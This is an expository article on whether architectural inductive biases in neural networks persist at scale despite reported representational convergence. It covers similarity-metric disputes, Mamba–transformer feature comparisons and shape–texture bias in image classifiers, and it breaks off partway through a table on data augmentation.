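# Architectural inductive biases that persist at scale despite representational convergence

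## Architectures, inductive bias and the claim of convergence

A neural network's architecture determines which units feed which, the order in which operations run, and where the network reuses the same weights. Training sets the weights but leaves the architecture fixed. Several architectures are widely used for images and text, and engineers choose among them largely on cost and accuracy. Some researchers now argue that this choice matters less as networks grow. They report that large networks of different designs, trained separately, arrange their representations of the same images or sentences in increasingly similar ways. This reported tendency is called representational convergence, and it raises the question of whether the choice of architecture still matters for large networks.

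### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a learner knows only that f(3) = 6 and has to predict f(4). The rule "double the input" gives 8, "add three" gives 7, and "always answer 6" gives 6. All three rules fit the data, so the choice between them has to come from the learner. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, point out that such a bias can come from a statistical prior, a penalty added during training, or the architecture itself.

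The quiz comes from an experiment in *What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020). They trained small networks on a single example, a string of a's paired with an equally long string of b's, and then tested them on strings up to ten symbols shorter or longer. A network that had learned to count would match the new length, while one that had memorized would repeat the old output. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights. Every run of an LSTM (long short-term memory, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time) counted perfectly when the training string had 40 symbols, but none did when it had 10. Transformers and convolutional networks, two designs described below, memorized in more than 90 percent of runs at every length.

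So the same example led different designs to different rules. But architecture may not explain every such preference. Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that changing network size or dropout (the random silencing of units during training) reversed a preference in only 3 of 136 settings, but the amount of dropout had a strong effect on a task with nested strings. Results for language are similar. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained networks of about 200,000 weights to turn statements into questions, using examples in which "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main auxiliary verb to the front" give the same answer. The two rules give different answers for a sentence such as "The salamanders who do sleep don't amuse my newt". On such sentences, a transformer with a built-in stack, a last-in-first-out memory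 suited to nested phrases, produced the whole correct question 32 percent of the time, compared with typically 0 percent in earlier work. But DuSell and Cotterell also cite studies in which ordinary networks came to prefer the grammatical rule after pre-training on a large corpus, or after training that continued long after performance had levelled off.

Data and training can also introduce inductive biases, so a difference between two models counts as architectural here only if it remains when data, objective and scale are matched. Few published comparisons fully meet this standard.

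### What each design does with its input

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring pixels, so distant parts of the image interact only after several layers. Battaglia and colleagues identify two assumptions in this design: locality (nearby pixels are related) and translation invariance (the same rule applies wherever a pattern appears). Both suit photographs, in which neighbouring pixels vary together and the statistics are similar across regions.

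A transformer uses attention layers to let each position in a sequence draw information directly from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. It compares each query with all the keys, and the closeness of each match sets how much of the corresponding value vector goes into the output. In matrix form, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the keys and softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. Information can therefore pass between any two positions in a single layer, however long the sequence. Attention takes no account of order, so the paper adds a code for position to each input. The design assumes little about which positions matter to which, but it does assume that a fixed number of rounds of exchange, one per layer,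 will be enough.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied this design to images with the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as if they were words. At the start of training, the position codes contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, these models scored a few percentage points below comparably sized ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. The gap disappeared with training on 14 to 300 million images. A large vision transformer and a large ResNet, pre-trained on the same 300 million images, reached 87.76 and 87.54 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

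Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", an early form of the view that the effects of architecture disappear at scale. Their evidence was about accuracy, but two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different features of the images, just as doubling and adding three both turn 3 into 6.

A recurrent model reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step it uses the same rule to compute a new fixed-size state from the old state and the current input. This builds in the assumptions that the rule does not depend on when an event happens and that everything worth keeping about the past fits into the state. Training is slow on long sequences because the steps have to run in order.

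In a linear recurrent model, the new state is a linear function of the old one. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe the best-known family, the state-space models, by hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ for the state and yₜ = Chₜ for the output, where xₜ is the input at step t. Two successive linear updates are equivalent to a single one, so a computer can combine steps in groups and train on the whole sequence in parallel. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every step. In Mamba, B, C and the step size depend on the current input, so the model can store one word and ignore another, while the update stays linear in the state. Gu and Dao describe the difference from transformers as one of compression. Attention keeps the entire context in memory, so it needs more memory and compute as the context grows. A recurrent model runs more efficiently, but its performance is limited by how well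 its state summarizes the context.

Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent ones. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Smith, Hajishirzi and Sabharwal (2026) replaced the sliding-window attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter transformer with Gated DeltaNet layers, a kind of linear recurrence. Attention is expected to look up particular items while the recurrence tracks a changing state, a division that *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) also describes. The same paper places Qwen3-Next in this class. A hybrid therefore rests on the assumption that sequences require both operations, and the model must learn during training how to divide the work between them.

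### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the claim of convergence. It argues that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their ...". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and a good enough learner recovers the reality behind them. The hypothesis has two distinct parts: that strong networks come to resemble each other, and that they do so because each is approaching an accurate model of which events in the world tend to occur together.

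To test the resemblance, Huh and colleagues needed a way to compare networks whose internal vectors have different numbers of dimensions and no common axes. They define a representation as a function f that assigns a vector to each input. Its kernel, K(i,j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, measures how similar two inputs are by the inner product of their vectors. Kernels from two networks describe the same list of inputs, so they can be compared entry by entry even when the vectors cannot. A similarity score measures how alike two networks' representations of the same inputs are.

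Huh and colleagues mainly use a score called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, let S₁(i) be the k inputs closest to it in the first network, and S₂(i) the k closest in the second. The overlap for that input is |S₁(i) ∩ S₂(i)| / k, and the score is the average over all inputs. If two networks share four of an image's ten nearest neighbours, that image contributes 0.4. The score is 1 if all neighbourhoods are identical, and would be about 0.01 for unrelated networks with k = 10 and a thousand images. Huh and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that ignores the order of the neighbours and everything farther away. They had started with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which takes all pairs of inputs into account, and saw only a very weak trend. They argue that the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. That may be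 true, but the convergence they report is mainly of close neighbourhoods.

In the image experiment, Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks by training a simple linear classifier on each model's representations. They counted a task as solved if the model came within 80 percent of the best model's score. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and computed the overlap within each group on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks resembled one another closely, while those that solved few varied much more.

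This is weaker evidence about architecture than it appears. The models were 17 vision transformers and 61 ResNets. The transformers ranged from tiny to giant and were trained with several different objectives, some on large image collections. The ResNets came in only two modest sizes, with 49 of them the smaller ResNet-18. Many were trained on synthetic images, and one was untrained. Design, size, data and objective therefore varied together, so a tight cluster among the most competent models could partly be a cluster of vision transformers. The result is consistent with the idea that competence brings similarity across architectures, but the experiment did not test this with other factors held fixed.

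A second experiment compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision model supplied a kernel over the pictures and the language model a kernel over the captions. The overlap between the kernels showed whether pictures that were close together also had captions that were close together. Huh and colleagues scored every pairing of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models, in a roughly linear relation. This is striking because the language models had learned from text and most of the vision models from images alone. But every network was a transformer, so the experiment varied the kind of data and held the broad design constant, whereas a test of architecture would vary the design and hold the data constant.

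The highest score in that comparison was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, roughly sixteen times what chance would give, but most neighbours were still unshared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major unexplained differences. Some of the gap must depend on how much information the pictures and captions share, because longer and more detailed captions raised the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is part of a separate dispute about how far such scores can be relied on.

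One small study does compare different architectures. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, October 2026) tested four transformers and one Mamba model, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 160 short texts. It measured how often a text had the same nearest neighbour in two models. At the final layer, the average across all pairs of models was 32 percent, against 0.6 percent by chance. The rate was 39 percent for pairs of transformers and 23 percent for pairs that included Mamba, and a second set of texts gave the same ordering. Much of that gap may reflect differences in the models' coordinate systems, because when Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps from one model's vectors to another's, the most accurate map was between Mamba and a transformer. Since Mamba was the only recurrent model in the sample, the study can't show whether the gap comes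 from recurrence or from something particular to that model. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) likewise reports that state-space models and transformers agree on close neighbours while their overall arrangements differ.

### Why networks might converge, and what that implies for architecture

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. Each leads to a different prediction about architecture and depends on a condition that some designs may not meet.

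The multitask scaling argument is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Each new task or training example rules some out, so a model that does everything well has few left to choose from. On this account, the data narrow the options, and any architecture that becomes competent ends up in the same shrinking set. Architecture should therefore matter least for general-purpose models trained on a lot of varied data. But on kinds of inputs that the training data did not cover, two models that both do well on the training tasks may still disagree, and their architectures' inductive biases can influence what they do.

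Under the capacity hypothesis, small networks of different designs may each miss the best representation and learn different substitutes. Larger networks can compute a wider range of functions, so if a single best representation exists, large networks "even of different architectures" should tend towards it. Architectural differences should therefore shrink with size, provided that growth makes the best representation attainable. Extra width does not remove every limit, however. A transformer of fixed depth and a recurrent model with a fixed-size state restrict computation in different ways, and no amount of training lets a network compute a function outside its design's expressive power (the set of functions that some setting of its weights can compute).

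The third proposal, simplicity bias, is that deep networks tend towards simple fits to the data, and larger ones more strongly. That would explain why a huge network does not find its own needlessly complicated solution. But this leads to convergence across architectures only if the same solutions are simple for all of them, and in the counting experiment they were not. Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured simplicity as description length, the amount of information a given learner needs to encode the remaining answers under a given rule. For the LSTM trained on 40 symbols, the description length was 0.01 nats (a unit of information, like the bit) for counting and 97.5 for memorizing. For transformers, it was more than 113 nats for counting and less than 12 for memorizing. As DuSell and Cotterell put it, simplicity "is always relative to the learner's parameterization". These were tiny networks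 trained on one example, and large models with abundant data may well differ less. Still, a stronger bias towards simplicity could make two architectures' solutions less alike wherever what is simple for one is not simple for the other.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for where convergence ends. They consider contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. In an idealized world where every observation preserves all the information in the event behind it, the best such learner has the kernel

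⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often the two coincide than chance would predict. Images and text then lead to the same kernel, because both inherit the probabilities of the underlying events. Nothing in the derivation refers to architecture. It describes the optimum of the training objective and takes for granted that the network can represent that optimum and that training finds it, which are the two points at which designs could differ. Real observations also lose information: no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", to take an example from the paper.

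The hypothesis still leaves room for architecture to matter. Huh and colleagues write that scale may be sufficient for convergence without being efficient, since different methods can improve at different rates as data and computation grow. Smith and colleagues report such a difference between their hybrid and a comparable transformer. Two designs that would eventually converge could therefore remain far apart at every size anyone can afford to train. Huh and colleagues also allow that part of the observed similarity arises because researchers favour systems that resemble human reasoning and designs that run well on the available hardware. They exempt systems built for one narrow purpose, which may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality.

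## What similar representations do and do not show

A high similarity score shows that architecture has stopped mattering only if the score reflects a real resemblance between the networks and if networks that resemble each other behave alike. Both assumptions can fail. In an example small enough to work through by hand, two networks have perfectly similar representations and give opposite answers.

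### Perfect similarity, opposite answers

Suppose every image shows either a cat or a car. The shape s is +1 for a cat and −1 for a car, and the texture t is +1 for fur and −1 for metal. In the training images, every cat has fur and every car is metal, so s = t. Model A represents only the shape, model B represents only the texture, and each outputs "cat" when its one internal number is +1. Both models classify every training image correctly.

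Linear CKA, the simplest form of centered kernel alignment, gives a way to compare them. Put each network's vectors into a matrix with one row per image, and shift each column so that its mean is zero. For two such matrices X and Y,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each network has a single feature, this reduces to the squared correlation between the two features. On the training images s and t are identical, so their correlation is 1 and CKA is 1.

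If the models are tested only on furry cars and metal cats, shape and texture are opposite on every image, so their correlation is −1 and CKA, which is its square, is again 1. Yet the models disagree on every image, because model A calls a furry car a car and a metal cat a cat, while model B does the reverse. More generally, if a share p of the test images have conflicting cues, and cats and cars are equally common among those images and among the rest, the correlation is 1 − 2p and CKA is (1 − 2p)².

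| Images with conflicting cues | Answers on which A and B disagree | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

CKA falls to 0 only on an equal mix of the two kinds of image. Neighbour overlap would not reveal the difference on the all-conflict set either, because flipping a sign leaves every distance between images unchanged.

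The score is insensitive to sign by design. The axes of a network's internal space are arbitrary, and a later layer can undo any flip or rotation, so neither should change the score. But once training ends, the later layers are fixed, and their outputs depend on particular directions in that space. The score therefore describes what a new classifier could extract from the representations, which may differ from how the existing classifier uses them.

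A large image model probably represents both shape and texture, but two models with identical representations of these cues can still weight them differently in the final layer. They will then disagree when the cues conflict.

Identical outputs do not imply similar representations either. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that computes its output as Wh(x), where h(x) is the representation and W is a final linear layer. Replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves the outputs unchanged but can greatly change the distances between representations.

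They tested this on linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of training runs at any finite sample size reached the preset level of agreement, whether measured by CKA, neighbours or distances. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more training examples. So if two designs were also trained differently, a low similarity score between them may come from the training rather than the designs, and need not imply that they behave differently.

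### How size alone can raise a score

Claims of convergence depend on similarity scores that rise as models grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, gives two reasons why these scores could rise with model size even between unrelated networks.

One is width, the number of dimensions in a network's internal vectors. When there are many dimensions and few test inputs, some directions in one network will line up with directions in the other by chance. The numerator of CKA is, up to scaling, the squared cross-covariance. For independent random vectors with uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, its expected value is d₁d₂/(n − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the two widths and n is the number of inputs. After normalization, the chance level of CKA is roughly proportional to d/n. In the comparison of images and captions that Huh and colleagues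 designed, d/n runs from 0.19 to 8, so the effect is not small.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs that could match by chance, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose steadily as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

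Width affects neighbour overlap much less. If the networks are unrelated, each of the k neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among the k neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. This value depends on n and on k, which the experimenter chooses, but not on width.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with what the same procedure gives when the pairing is wrong. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each picture goes with a random caption, apply the same shuffle to all its layers, and again take the highest score over all layer pairs. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range of chance results. The threshold c is set near the top of that range, usually at the 95th percentile, and the calibrated score is

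max[(T − c) / (Tₘₐₓ − c), 0],

where T is the observed score and Tₘₐₓ the highest possible one, usually 1. Perfect similarity still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0.

Calibration can reverse a trend, so that scores that rise with model size fall once they are calibrated. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, which gives a calibrated score of 0.10/0.60, or 0.17. If a larger model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55, its calibrated score is 0.05/0.45, or 0.11.

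Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of points after rotating one to fit the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that the models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are.

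From this they propose that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, but they see little evidence that networks converge on one overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's writing on relations between things. They present it as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that shared an overall arrangement would also share its neighbourhoods, but the reverse does not follow.

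### The replies of autumn 2026

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on numerical distances or similarities. Either difference could explain the contrast between their results.

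They therefore built a global score that ignores distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. They then counted the links that two networks' trees share. After calibration, all 204 model pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. At their loosest setting, where a 10 percent difference in length reduces a link's weight by about 9 percent, the local score kept 85.6 percent of its value and the global score kept 83.0 percent. At a setting ten times stricter, they kept 39.2 and 34.9 percent.

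A stricter test must lower the score, so the drop alone proves little. The score's growth with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but agree much less on distances.

The global half of that conclusion is doubtful. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links must make up at least half of the tree, and in the vision–language pairs tested, they accounted for about 88 percent of the links that two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model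 size.

They object to the calibration behind the Aristotelian result. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer because it depends on how many directions a layer's vectors effectively spread over. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold for the highest score, even if the two networks agree more at another pair. One layer with widely spread vectors can therefore raise the threshold for the whole model.

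The effect was large in some model families. The table gives the correlation, averaged over vision models, between language-model size and the maximum CKA over layers.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained. In the other families, the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, and then calibrated, the trend kept its direction in all four families.

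This reopens the question of global convergence but does not settle it. Only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA were tested, too few for a statistically convincing trend. The results also depend on how the vectors are normalized. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, switching to an equally ordinary normalization changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Neighbour overlap has been more robust than CKA, but it is also sensitive to this choice.

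The overlap score also depends on the number of test inputs. Shi and colleagues discuss *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026), which found that overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on large test sets. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, the median overlap with k = 10 fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. This is partly because the test becomes harder, since ten neighbours are the closest 4 percent of the small set but the closest 0.06 percent of the large one. When k grew in proportion to the set, the score stayed nearly stable. Chance overlap also fell, from about 0.04 to 0.0006, so the lower score on the large set is a much larger multiple of chance.

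Pretrained vision and language models seem to differ in which distant pairs they place farther apart. Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealized model, two training objectives can produce a milder difference, in which distances are stretched but keep the same order. But in the pretrained models, allowing for such a stretch explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit did.

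All the pretrained networks in this dispute are transformers, so even a clear answer would say nothing direct about recurrent models or convolutional networks.

### Models that agree inside and differ in their answers

The cat and car models are artificial. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a similar gap in 16 real language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and used CKA to compare the internal vectors at the last word of each problem.

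Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar on problems that most models failed than on problems that most solved, which counts against the idea that similarity comes from representing the world correctly. Among the 14 models in the main comparison, average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four solved and 0.830 on those that ten or more solved. The gap was about the same when they added the two largest models. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they present this as an after-the-fact explanation.

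Pairs of models that gave different answers also had more similar representations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). The similarity depended on the stage of processing. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

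The width effect makes some of these numbers hard to trust. The CKA scores were not calibrated, and each group of hard or easy problems contained only about 200 items, while models of this size have internal vectors with thousands of dimensions. The trained models averaged 0.612 over all 800 problems but more than 0.8 within the smaller groups. The width effect would produce this pattern, although the layers compared may have differed too. The groups of same and different answers varied in size from pair to pair, so the gap between 0.906 and 0.951 could partly reflect the number of problems in each. The difference between easy and hard problems is more reliable, because neighbour overlap also showed it (0.584 against 0.645).

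Inflation can't explain the low figure of 0.274. But another analysis in the same paper gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, and it is hard to see how both figures can describe the late stages of the same networks. The claim that similarity drops sharply once a model starts to form its answer needs replication with calibrated scores.

As a control, Usama and Chang also compared untrained networks, with random weights, and found them more alike than the trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on CKA, and 0.592 against 0.435 on neighbour overlap). With five neighbours and 800 problems, chance overlap would be below 0.01, so width cannot account for this. Processing the same texts with broadly the same transformer design was enough to make the networks similar. High similarity between two transformers may therefore owe a good deal to what they shared before training, in which case a shared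 architecture helps to produce the convergence.

### Features and circuits in Mamba and transformers

Comparing Mamba with a transformer is a better test because the two designs handle earlier text very differently. Several researchers have compared individual features in the two using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a long list of components, called features, with only a few active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a punctuation mark or a topic.

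*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer. The two models are similar in size, use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) and were trained on the same text, the Pile. This is close to the matched comparison that a claim about architecture requires. Wang and colleagues extracted 24,576 features from each layer and ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

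The average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba features was 0.74. For comparison, matching Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed gave 0.76, and matching two sets of features extracted from the same model gave 0.81. By this measure, replacing attention with a recurrent state changed the features only slightly more than changing the random seed did. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 tended to have its match near layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

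The gap of 0.02 may be an underestimate because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates for its best match as in the comparison between seeds. This is a milder form of the depth effect. The average also combines kinds of features that matched to different degrees. Features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a digit or a suffix, while features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The complex features also matched less well between two Pythias, so their lower correlations are not specific to Mamba, but the two designs could still differ more on these patterns than on simple vocabulary.

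Wang and colleagues also compared the induction circuit. A circuit is a group of components that carries out a recognizable operation. Induction means continuing a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A", the model predicts B. In a transformer, one attention head records at B's position that the preceding token was A. When A appears again, another head uses that record to find B and copy it.

To find the equivalent in Mamba, Wang and colleagues replaced selected internal signals with signals from an altered text and observed how the prediction changed. Replacing signals in layer 17 had the largest effect. A short convolution there combines A and B and writes the pair into the recurrent state. When A appears again, the model reads B from that state. Both designs follow the same abstract procedure of storing a pair and looking it up by its first member. But Mamba writes the pair one position late,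 at the token after B, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98 percent of the features in Mamba-130M align with a feature in Pythia-70M, but the details do not support so strong a claim. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of positions where both were active by the number where at least one was. The best matches scored between 0.234 and 0.412, so even in the closest pair, both features were active at only about 41 percent of the positions where either was. They chose the cut-off for "aligned", 0.35, after looking at the distribution of these scores.

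Nagaraj and colleagues also did not estimate what unrelated features would score, which can be high. If one feature is active at 40 percent of positions and the other at nearly all, the score is about 0.4 whatever the features respond to. The researchers acknowledge the lack of a baseline and the unequal lists of features (12,288 for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia), and their study adds little evidence of similarity.

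Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in a short passage of an appendix to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. Mamba and a transformer had an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and just 5 percent of features transferred from one to the other. They conclude that features that look alike often encode different information.

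| | Wang and colleagues | Nagaraj and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer compared with Mamba-130M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small (124M) |
| Same training data | Yes | Nearly (one set without duplicates) | No |
| Features extracted | 24,576 per layer in each model | 12,288 and 32,768, from one middle layer each | Vectors compressed to 230 dimensions, then a dictionary of 512 |
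| Main result | Average best correlation of 0.74, against 0.76 for another seed | 99.98% "aligned", with scores of 0.234 to 0.412 | Activation similarity 0.78, functional similarity 0.23, 5% transferable |

Separating when a feature is active from what the model does with it resolves much of the conflict. Wang and colleagues and Mohan and colleagues both find considerable similarity in when features are active, though their figures of 0.74 and 0.78 are not on the same scale. The disagreement is about how models use those features, which correlations between features do not measure. In the toy example, Models A and B would appear similar in feature activity on their training images even though they use different cues.

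There are also reasons to doubt that architecture caused the low functional score. The models in that comparison had different training data. The autoencoder compressed each vector into fewer dimensions instead of expanding it into more, which tends to mix several concepts into one feature and makes clean matches less likely. There is also no corresponding figure for two transformers to compare with the 5 percent. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 1 to 5 percent of individual neurons matched between transformers that differed in their random seed. Neurons and features are different units, but the example shows that a low percentage is hard to interpret when the effect of the seed hasn't been measured.

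Mohan and colleagues have more direct evidence of a difference in function. They disabled parts of each network linked to factual knowledge and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the missing word less well. In Mamba, perplexity rose by 46 to 475 percent across all nine types of fact they tested. In the transformer, it rose by at most about 22 percent, and for most types of fact it fell. This could mean that Mamba concentrates its knowledge in fewer places. But they chose which parts of Mamba to disable by their link to a step-size parameter that transformers don't have, so it is unclear whether they disabled comparable amounts of each network.

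On present evidence, small Mamba and transformer models trained on the same text learn many of the same simple features and at least one similar circuit. It is not yet known whether they use those features in the same way. The main comparisons used models with at most 160 million parameters, so the results cannot show what happens at scale. The results also come mostly from ordinary web pages and Wikipedia articles, where two different rules can easily produce the same activity, just as rules based on shape and texture did in training.

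## Shape and texture in image classifiers

On ordinary photographs, a network that relies on shape and one that relies on texture usually give the same answers, so distinguishing them requires images in which the two cues conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created such images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* and found that convolutional networks (CNNs) mostly answered by texture, whereas people answered by shape. The texture bias seemed to be built into convolution, and early comparisons with vision transformers appeared to support this, but later experiments traced much of the difference to training.

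### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, including cat, car, elephant and clock. They took shapes from 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, and textures from 48 other images. Animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur, while those for bottles and other manufactured objects were pictures crowded with many copies of the object. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then used style transfer to repaint the objects with the textures, making five images for each combination of shape category and texture category, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the 1,280 resulting images, 80 have a shape and texture from the same category, which leaves 1,200 with a conflict.

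Ten people and four convolutional networks classified the images. Each person saw an image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which Geirhos and colleagues mapped to the 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

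shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. All four networks are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet, so something other than convolution must account for the 26-point gap between AlexNet and VGG-16.

The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, and there can be many of them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 that chose the shape's category for 11.7 percent of the images and the texture's category for 48.4 percent. Out of 1,200 images, that is about 140 shape answers, 581 texture answers and 479 that match neither. The shape bias is 140/(140 + 581), or 19 percent. If a change in training turned 200 of the texture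 answers into answers that match neither, the shape bias would rise to 140/(140 + 381), or 27 percent, even though the network would recognize no more shapes than before.

A shape bias score also means little without the shape and texture accuracies used to calculate it, because two models with nearly the same score can differ in how often they identify the shape. Hermann and colleagues trained one AlexNet with the usual labels and another to recognize altered copies of the same picture. Their shape biases were 29.8 and 29.9 percent, but the first identified the shape in 17.5 percent of the images and the second in 12.6 percent.

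### How training changes the preference

Convolutional networks can learn to rely more on shape than on texture. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with that of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent, compared with 22 percent for one trained on the original pictures. Its accuracy on the original ImageNet was 60 percent, compared with 76 percent for the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the usual texture bias came from ImageNet, where local texture is often enough to identify an object, and not from the network's design.

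Hermann and colleagues got a similar effect with less artificial pictures by using data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
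| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
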